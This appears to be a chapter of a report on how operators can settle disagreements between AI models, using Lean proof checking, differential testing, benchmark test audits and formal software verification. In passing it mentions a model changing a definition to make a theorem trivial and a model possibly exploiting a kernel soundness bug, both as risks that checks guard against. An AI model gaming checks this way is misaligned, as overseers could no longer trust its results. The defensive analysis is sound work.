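A *proof assistant*, a program that checks a mathematical proof down to the basic rules of logic, is a cheaper and more accurate referee than any in the examples so far. Checking an ordinary proof costs cents, and the program almost never accepts a wrong one. By the rule of the previous section, an operator should therefore run it on every formal proof, whether or not two models disagree. Most of the cost of settling a mathematical dispute comes from writing the proof in the program's language and confirming that the statement it proves is the one in dispute.

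### How Lean checks a proof

The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Lean rests on type theory, a foundation for mathematics that logicians can translate into the more familiar set theory and back. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a pair (p, q), where p is a proof of P and q a proof of Q, and returns (q, p). Checking the proof means confirming that the first item returned is a proof of Q and the second a proof of P. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each by the same fixed rules.

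Authors rarely write these steps by hand. They write commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and other programs search for the steps. Faults in those programs, or in a language model that writes the commands, don't endanger the result, because the kernel checks the resulting steps. A 17-million-line proof takes longer to check than a ten-line one, but the verdict is just as reliable, and nobody has to trust the author or follow the argument.

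Suppose that the inequality on which models A and B disagreed in the first section is

a/(b+c) + b/(c+a) + c/(a+b) ≥ 3/2 for all positive a, b and c.

If A's proof passes, the inequality holds. If the check confirms that B's three numbers violate the inequality, A's proof contains an error. In either case, nobody has to find the mistake in the losing argument. It makes sense to check B's numbers first, because evaluating three fractions takes the computer less than a second. If neither passes, the check doesn't settle the dispute. A's proof may be wrong, or it may be right but skip a step that Lean requires. A proof assistant is therefore very accurate when it settles a dispute, but it leaves some disputes unsettled.

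### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's example states it in Lean for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

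Suppose A upholds Fermat's Last Theorem and B denies it, but the formal statement doesn't exclude zero. B can submit zeros as a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept them as a refutation of the formal statement. If someone then tries to exclude zero but types a < 0 instead of a > 0, the statement no longer covers any case, because no natural number is below zero, and A can prove it in one line. Both proofs are correct, but neither settles the disagreement about Fermat's theorem.

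Both models can even pass. If A states the inequality for real numbers and B states it for natural numbers, Lean accepts A's proof and B's refutation, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. With a = b = c = 1, each fraction on the left becomes 0, the 3/2 on the right becomes 1, and the inequality fails. An operator who sees both pass should compare the two statements before suspecting the kernel.

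The best protection is to fix the statement before either model starts. Someone writes a short file that contains the formal statement, with a gap for the proof. The file imports only Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose contributors have reviewed its definitions. A program then checks that the theorem a model has proved is the one in the file. This also catches a model that has changed a definition to make the theorem trivial.

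Reading the statement can take a minute or many days. Mathlib contains a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they wrote it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In the formal version, every zero of this function has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal version also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined but Lean has to assign it some value. A number theorist can read the line at once, because other experts have already vetted the definitions behind it.

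Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the trickiest of them. At an assumed 100 lines an hour and $100 an hour, checking all 5,600 lines would cost $5,600, although that cost could be spread over later disputes about the same groups.

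Buzzard considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is reasonable for a theorem that claims a list is complete, since an error that removed a group from the list would make the theorem false and a proof impossible. But a proof does not rule out an error that makes the statement easier to prove, such as the mistyped a < 0.

The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than the paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could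 easily assume that it does.

### What the writing and the run cost

Until recently, writing a formal proof took so much work that few disputes could justify it. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI models took over most of this work, which mathematicians call *autoformalisation*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (4 September 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own, to formalise a known proof of Fermat's theorem. Reviewers had needed months to check the original 129-page proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and, as Hales notes, released a Lean version with it.

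The price in dollars is harder to establish. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares the 17 hours it took to formalise the Navier–Stokes result with an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page, and infers that the cost has fallen about ten-thousandfold. But the 17 hours are elapsed machine time and the 40 hours are human labour, so the ratio doesn't measure a change in price.

For ordinary research papers, the human labour is now modest. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that he and a colleague began in February 2026, when the task was still difficult, and had two of their papers formalised in Lean within a month. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have since done the same. He believes that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow his instructions. After about ten hours of classes, he could check with confidence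 that the models had formalised his papers correctly. In the settlement cost formula, those hours are part of K, the cost of building the referee, and he can spread them over every later paper.

The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of how much work it can take to run a machine check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent programs had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof.

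*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. At an assumed price of 5 cents per thread-hour, the two runs cost about $1.85 and 17 cents. Compiling the code beforehand takes a much bigger machine than most people own. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

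Running several kernels protects against a bug in any one of them. Lean's kernel has had at least one *soundness bug*, a fault that could let a false proof through, and a model under strong pressure to produce proofs might find another. A faulty proof that exploits a bug in one kernel is unlikely to pass a kernel that other people wrote in another programming language. One kernel, con-leche, also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. The kernels ran on an exported list of proof steps, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

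In each failure in Sutherland's log, a checker did not accept its input but found no error in it. Older versions of two checkers could not process one of the definitions. Another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after he raised the limit.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it after five hours. The shorter version is easier to handle and perhaps to study, but it didn't make the theorem more certain. Rubinstein is also writing an account that people can read. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. Understanding why the hypothesis is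 true may take years, although settling whether it is true took a day.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Models still write most of their proofs in prose. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone competent still has to judge whether each problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it.

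A formal proof of a theorem doesn't always show that the written proof of the same theorem is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it does if the dispute is about the written argument, for instance because another mathematician wants to reuse its method.

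A single error can affect several prose proofs, as happened in OpenAI's October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three, none of which had Lean code. These withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate among the nearly 400 manuscripts without code, because nobody had checked the rest by the day after release.

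Where no formal proof exists, a language model can judge a proof written in natural language. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested how well inexpensive models do this on 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A human expert had graded each attempt from 0 to 7. The model read the problem, a correct reference solution and the attempt, then gave a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Grades of 6 and above counted as a pass.

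On a sample of 200 proof attempts, the best inexpensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time at $0.0016 per proof. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it 85.5% of the time at $0.16 per proof. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but Claude Opus 4.7 cost 100 times as much. A judge that rejected every attempt would have matched the human decision 71.5% of the time, because humans failed that share of the attempts.

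Grayzel also ran three judges on all 1,000 attempts, at a combined cost of less than a cent per attempt. Readers can calculate from his published rates how the human decision varied with the number of judges in favour.

| Judges who passed the proof | Attempts | Attempts the human also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 310 | 265 (85%) |
| Two | 108 | 46 (43%) |
| One or none | 582 | 30 (5%) |

A majority vote of the three judges conflicts with the human grade on 137 attempts. Sending a human the 108 attempts with two votes in favour would remove 62 of these conflicts, while sending 108 attempts chosen at random would remove about 15. Routing disagreements to an expert works well here because the judges' votes cost almost nothing compared with the expert's time.

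The human grades are open to dispute, however. Under the stricter rule that all three judges must pass a proof, the judges conflicted with the human on 121 attempts. They passed 45 that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the judges in 18 cases, or 45%, and with the human in 22. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The sample also overrepresented attempts that the judges passed and the human failed. Weighting the two kinds of conflict by their actual numbers raises the judges' share to about 48%.

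GPT-5.5 did not usually side with the human, although a stronger model should have if the judges had simply been making mathematical mistakes. Its explanations suggest why. The model usually reconstructed the argument, accepted its outline, and then based its grade on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two graders can agree on all the mathematics and still disagree on such a point. The answer depends on the rules of the competition, so a clearer marking scheme would help more than a judge that is better at mathematics.

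The grading scale also caused some of the conflicts. The human had given 32 of the 45 wrongly passed attempts a 4 or a 5, grades the judges could not use. A judge that assessed a proof as mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 was a pass. GPT-5.5 was limited to the same four grades, so it could not settle these cases properly either.

Lean prevents disputes about what an author may leave out of a proof, because every step must follow from the rules or from a theorem already proved. But it rejects a nearly complete proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense, so it can't help a teacher decide whether an incomplete proof deserves a 4 or a 6.

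Grayzel's figures do not apply to new research, because his judges were given a correct solution, which an open problem does not have. He cites a separate study that provided no reference solutions, in which inexpensive judges were about 10% less accurate than the leading models. Rankings also changed between test sets. The judge that agreed least with the human graders on the Olympiad problems agreed most on a second collection of proofs.

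### Two numbers and no proof

Many mathematical questions require only a final answer. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, a mismatch between two such answers was a better sign of error on school mathematics than on any other task. But a referee can't check a bare number step by step, and a model can reach the right number by an invalid argument.

Some numerical answers are easy to check by calculation, without a proof. If A and B give different solutions to an equation, the referee can substitute both into it. If they disagree on how many ways there are to cover a 2-by-10 board with dominoes, a short program can list all 89.

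In other cases, a calculation can refute one model's answer without proving the other's. Suppose models A and B are asked for the largest number that a/(b+c) + b/(c+a) + c/(a+b) never falls below when a, b and c are positive. A answers 3/2 and B answers 2. Setting all three variables to 1 gives exactly 3/2, so B is wrong and the answer cannot exceed 3/2. Some other choice of numbers might still give a smaller value, such as 1.4, so showing that A is right requires a proof covering all positive numbers, which neither model has offered. The operator can ask A for a proof and have Lean check it, or accept A's answer with less confidence if little depends on it.

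### What disagreement is still good for

Once a proof is in Lean, checking it takes so little effort that a second model's opinion adds nothing. Disagreement is more useful earlier, when someone has to decide which of many prose proofs to formalise first. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. If carefully reviewed formalisation remains scarce, the order in which proofs are formalised matters.

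The order in which manuscripts are formalised should depend on how many papers build on each one, as well as on the models' votes. Suppose that two manuscripts would take the same amount of work to formalise. Three judges split two to one in favour of the first, and no other paper depends on it. All three pass the second, and five papers build on it. If the rates in the table applied to research papers, the first would have a 57% chance of being wrong and the second about 15%. But an error in the second would make all six papers faulty, so formalising it would expose about 0.9 faulty papers on average, against 0.57 for the first. The manuscript on which the judges agree should therefore come first. The order can change again if the definitions for one of the manuscripts are not yet in Mathlib, since writing and reviewing them may take more work than the proof.

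The same reasoning applies within a single long proof. Taylor notes that a paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six largely independent parts. He formalises parts as "checkpoints" before building on them. If two models disagree about one part, it makes sense to formalise that part early, especially if other parts rely on it.

Disagreement between models can also expose errors in the formal statement, since the kernel cannot check whether it matches the intended theorem. An operator can ask two models to translate the same theorem into Lean independently and then to prove the translations equivalent. If one model allows zero in Fermat's theorem and the other does not, the proof will fail, and a mathematician can use the case a = b = c = 0 to find the discrepancy. But if both models mistakenly allow zero, their statements will be equivalent,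 so someone still has to read them.

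## Software: settling by running the code

Two models that give different numbers plainly disagree, but two programs for the same task nearly always differ in their text, even if they do exactly the same thing. To find out whether the models really disagree, an operator has to run both programs and compare the results. A run typically costs a fraction of a cent and can settle much of a dispute about what the programs do. It is far less useful when the models disagree about how to organise the code or about requirements that nobody has written down.

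### Finding an input on which two programs differ

*Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs until their outputs differ on one of them, called a distinguishing input. The referee then only has to decide which of the two outputs is right, instead of comparing two programs that may each be thousands of lines long.

Suppose that models A and B each write a parser that converts dates such as "17/05/2026" into a day, a month and a year. If a date is valid in either order, A reads the first number as the day and B reads it as the month, so for "03/04/2026" A returns 3 April and B returns 4 March. Otherwise, both parsers use the only valid order. The operator generates random dates from 2026, writes them with the day first, and runs both parsers on them. The results differ when both numbers are 12 or less and not equal, which is true of 132 of the year's 365 dates, so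 the operator finds a difference after about three tests on average.

Other differences are much rarer. A year divisible by four has a 29 February, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. Suppose that A forgets this exception and B applies it, and that the operator has already made both parsers read the day first. For dates from 2000 to 2199, only "29/02/2100" then exposes the difference, one of 73,050 possible inputs. If a share p of all inputs are distinguishing inputs, the chance that N random tests include at least one is

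1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each random test has a 1 in 73,050 chance of exposing the difference, 10,000 tests have a 13% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes about 219,000. A computer can try all 73,050 dates in seconds. Most programs accept far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers concentrate on boundary cases such as the last days of months, century years and empty strings.

The same formula applies when the parsers agree. If N random tests reveal no difference, we can say with 95% confidence that the parsers differ on less than 3/N of inputs, which is 0.03% after 10,000 matching results. This holds only for the kind of inputs the operator generated, and both parsers may still make the same mistake. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether some input would make their results differ, just as none can decide for every program whether it halts.

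An input on which two programs give different results may be too long for a person to read. If two date parsers give different results for a file of 10,000 dates, a tool can cut the file in half, run both parsers on each half, keep a half on which the results still differ, and repeat. If the parsers treat each date separately, at most 14 cuts leave a single date for the referee to check.

### The oracle problem

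Software testers call a source of correct outputs an *oracle*. Differential testing can find a disagreement without an oracle but needs one to settle it. The *oracle problem* is that for many inputs no practical oracle exists. For "29/02/2100", the oracle is the published calendar rule, which takes a minute to look up. For "03/04/2026", no rule helps because day-first and month-first dates are both in common use, so only someone who knows where the dates come from can settle the disagreement.

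Sometimes an older program can serve as the oracle. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an article by a company that makes coding agents, quotes a task of this kind from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model has to replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with code that runs at least 5,000 times faster. A hidden checker compares the new code's results with those of NetworkX on many sorts of network, including empty ones. Since the aim is a drop-in replacement, NetworkX's results are correct by definition, and nobody has to work out the expected results separately.

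Crashes need no oracle either, because a program that crashes is almost always wrong, whatever it should have returned. But many faults never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, for example by swapping day and month. Such faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

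Testers can also check whether a program is consistent with itself. If they write out a parsed date and parse the result again, they should get the same date. This check exposes a parser that loses a day, but not a program that swaps day and month both when reading and when writing.

When none of these is available, the operator can ask the user. One method runs several candidate programs on many inputs and groups the programs that return the same results. It then picks the input that divides the candidates most evenly, as query by committee does, shows the user that input and the competing outputs, and asks which is correct. For example, it might ask whether "03/04/2026" means 3 April or 4 March. It discards the candidates that gave the other output and repeats the process. Three questions are enough to choose among eight candidates that all behave differently, provided each question halves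 the remaining candidates.

A user who can't read code can answer such a question in seconds. The options should include "it doesn't matter" as well as "neither", because some differences, such as the wording of an error message, are harmless. The operator can keep each answer as a test for later programs, so the effort of answering once can help settle many disputes. But the questions cover only the points where the candidates differ, and the user may not know the answer.

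### Tests that reject correct programs

Someone writes a test suite once, recording an oracle's answers for a set of inputs, and a computer can then check any number of programs against it. Benchmarks for coding models often work like this. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it, and the repair is accepted if it passes hidden tests. These tests come from the project's own repair of the fault, so they sometimes check details that the description never mentions.

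OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

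The percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found hard. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. Having the faults concentrated in the hard tasks is a particular problem for an operator who uses the tests to settle disagreements. Two strong models will both solve the easy tasks, so they will disagree mostly on the hard ones, where the tests are least reliable.

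Faulty tests can also settle a disagreement in favour of the wrong model. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. In one task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A second model that wrote a correct repair from the description alone would have failed the tests.

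OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, with disagreements sent for further investigation, and found 249 broken.

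Some of the broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that cover so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Differential testing can help here, because an operator with two repairs that both pass can still run them on the same inputs and compare the results. If only one repair is complete, the results should differ on some input.

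### Correct programs that maintainers reject

Passing the tests doesn't mean that a project will accept the code. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change, called a *pull request*, and decide whether to merge it into the main version. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with test results on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The pull requests covered 95 tasks, and the agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

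To measure how much the maintainers' decisions vary, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which changes came from people. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

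The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes did not fix the fault or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and others were of poor quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More thorough tests could in principle have caught the changes that didn't work or that broke other code, but not most of those rejected only for quality. The reasons varied by model. The maintainers accepted only slightly more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus's rejected changes worked and failed only on quality. GPT-5's changes were of much lower quality than those of the Anthropic models.

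METR does not conclude that the agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review, and METR thinks better prompting would solve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers one benchmark and one agent set-up, and its newest model dates from 2025, so current models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is growing.

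The 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the maintainers considered the tests wrong on only one. That is a lower rate than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The samples also differ, since OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample included older models that probably failed many sound tests.

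The 68% figure is also a reason to be cautious about using maintainers as referees. If a maintainer accepts each good change with a probability of 68%, independently of her other decisions, she will accept one of two equally good changes and reject the other 44% of the time. The real share is lower if her decisions depend on lasting differences between the changes, but one maintainer's verdict is still weak evidence that one change is better. Most of the variation seems to concern finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human-written changes, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable.

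### Writing a maintainer's judgement down

Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark to grade what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and marking criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that fails one. Such a change scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total.

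The benchmark replaces part of the maintainer's reading with programs. One check runs the model's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. Another limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. A language model adapts the reference tests to the names in the solution before they run, so that a correct solution isn't rejected over a function name. A language model also grades readability and style against written instructions.

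Differential testing cannot find a defect that leaves a program's output unchanged. In one task, the model has to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning that a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. On every input, the program prints the same text as the version the maintainer wants. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a blocker.

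FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that a model should infer from the code. For example, if the task description mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a good solution fixes both. At launch, the highest scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

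Maintainers can also miss faults. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. An AI agent found a security hole in one of these merged changes, and Cognition reported it to the maintainer.

Writing criteria this carefully is worthwhile only if they will be used to grade many changes. At an assumed $100 an hour, 40 hours of work cost $4,000, or $8 per attempt if a benchmark uses the criteria to grade 500 attempts. In everyday work, a project merges a given repair once, so the whole $4,000 would be spent on judging two competing versions. Paying a maintainer to read both would cost far less, though her verdict may be less reliable.

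### When a fallible referee checks too much

A coding agent works in steps, such as opening a file, editing a line or running a test, and a referee can intervene at each of them. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small language model to act as the referee by scoring the agent's proposed steps. If a score falls below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the one it scores highest. The referee's low score triggers the intervention, rather than a disagreement between two models, but both cases raise the question of how often to call a fallible referee.

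On 202 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent solved 68.48% without a verifier, give or take about 3.5 points between runs. With one version of this verifier, it solved 72.28% when the verifier compared alternatives at only 0.47% of steps, and 67.16% when it did so at every step. Neither result is clearly different from using no verifier. The researchers also used these 202 tasks to choose the threshold, which biases the comparison in favor of selective checking. On all 500 tasks, the agent solved 76.93% with the same version checking 0.45% of steps, and 75.47% without a verifier. The difference is about seven tasks, which is also close to the normal variation between runs.

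Checking every step can do harm, because most steps are already good and a referee who makes mistakes may spoil more than she fixes. Checking every case on which two models agree can do harm for the same reason.

Zou and colleagues suggest a second reason. They removed near-duplicates from the training data, so the verifier learned from sets of clearly different steps by weak and strong models. In use, all the alternatives come from the same agent and may differ only slightly, which makes it harder to pick the best. If this explanation is right, a referee's accuracy depends on the pair of answers as well as on the referee, and conflicting answers from two models may be easier to judge than two attempts by one.

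The study also shows how much a better referee would help. With three complete attempts at every task, a perfect referee would have solved 82.2% of the tasks by picking a successful attempt whenever there was one. The agent's own model could not reliably recognise successful attempts. When it picked, it solved 75.85% of the tasks, barely more than a single attempt, at three and a half times the cost.

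### Proofs about programs

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody runs. *Formal verification* proves that a program meets its specification on every input, and a proof checker confirms each step, as in mathematics. Until recently, this took so much skilled work that it was rarely worth doing to settle a dispute about code. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, or $4 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year.

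Proving some properties of software takes much less work with AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to open-source software and watches for crashes.

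The researchers turned these random tests into statements about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, within a model of Linux and one type of processor. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports hundreds of them.

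It is convenient to prove that a program never crashes because almost every program needs this property, so nobody has to write a new specification for each library. But both date parsers could be proven never to crash and still disagree about "03/04/2026". Proving that a parser returns the right date requires someone to define the right date first, which is easier where a published standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard.

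Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) describe most of the other obstacles in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, which analyses 29 interviews with people who verify software. Most were researchers, and many had helped to build the tools they used. Even in this sympathetic group, one participant called verification "ridiculously expensive". Nineteen said that it requires a lot of expertise, and twelve named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts. Twelve mentioned the problem of maintaining proofs, since a change to the program can invalidate its proof. Eleven considered verification practical only where the requirements are well defined, and twenty-two said that whether it is worth the effort depends on how critical the software is.

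These interviews took place before AI models could write proofs on this scale, and eight participants already hoped that AI would help. Models now do much of the work that used to require a specialist, and they can probably also repair proofs when a program changes. They help less with deciding what to prove. One participant called transcribing the user's intent the bottleneck, and another found specifications harder to understand than the code itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the main constraint. Both work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it matches what mathematicians have found with formal theorem statements.

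Formal specifications can also help with the oracle problem. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model of a system can serve as a reference for testing even before anyone has proved that the code conforms to it. An operator with such a model can use it to judge both parsers on every distinguishing input. Without one, the operator can try to prove that the two parsers always return the same result. A proof would settle the dispute about their behaviour without defining the right date, but both parsers could still be wrong.

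### Which disputes about code are cheap to settle

A dispute about code takes little effort to settle if it is about what the code does on a given input and someone has already decided what the code should do. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a small program such as the date parser.

| What the two versions disagree about | What settles it | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output on an input, with a written rule | A run and a look at the rule | Cents to a few dollars |
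| Output on an input, without a rule | A run and one question to the user | A few minutes of the user's time |
| Speed | Timing both versions | Cents |
| Whether any input causes a crash | An input that crashes the program, or a proof that none exists | Cents for the input, much more for the proof |
| Whether a repair covers every instance of a bug | A search through the code, then a test for each instance | Minutes to hours |
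| Design and maintainability | A maintainer's judgement | Tens to hundreds of dollars, with an uncertain verdict |

It makes sense to settle the behaviour first. If a few cents' worth of tests show that one version is wrong, a maintainer doesn't have to read it. Suppose reading two versions takes her an hour, at $100, and tests alone can settle 40% of the disputes. Running the tests first then lowers the average cost per dispute from $100 to about $60. But the tests have to be sound, since a faulty one may rule out the better version before she sees it.

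Unstated requirements take effort to settle mainly the first time. Once the maintainer has said that every line of a warning must go through LOG_WARNING, a simple program can check the rule in all later changes. The hard part is noticing that the rule exists, and a disagreement between two models can help with that. If one model uses LOG_WARNING throughout and the other uses it only for the first line, someone comparing their code can see the difference and ask which is right, even though no test would have revealed it.

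Design disputes are harder to turn into rules. Suppose A writes its own 200-line date parser, B calls a library the project already uses, and both return the same results. Most maintainers would prefer B's version because it leaves them less code to look after, but A's may be better if the library is slow or abandoned. They may not find out which version is easier to maintain until somebody has to change the code, perhaps years later, and by then they will have only the version they chose.

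## Facts: settling by looking the answer up

The date of a treaty is usually recorded somewhere, though no proof or test run can establish it. To settle a factual dispute by lookup, the referee isolates the claim, finds a source that covers it, judges whether that source is authoritative and current, and compares it with the two answers. For the treaty that A dates to 3 March and B to 13 March, the claim is a single date, the official register is the obvious authority, and the comparison takes seconds. If the register is online, the ruling takes a few minutes.

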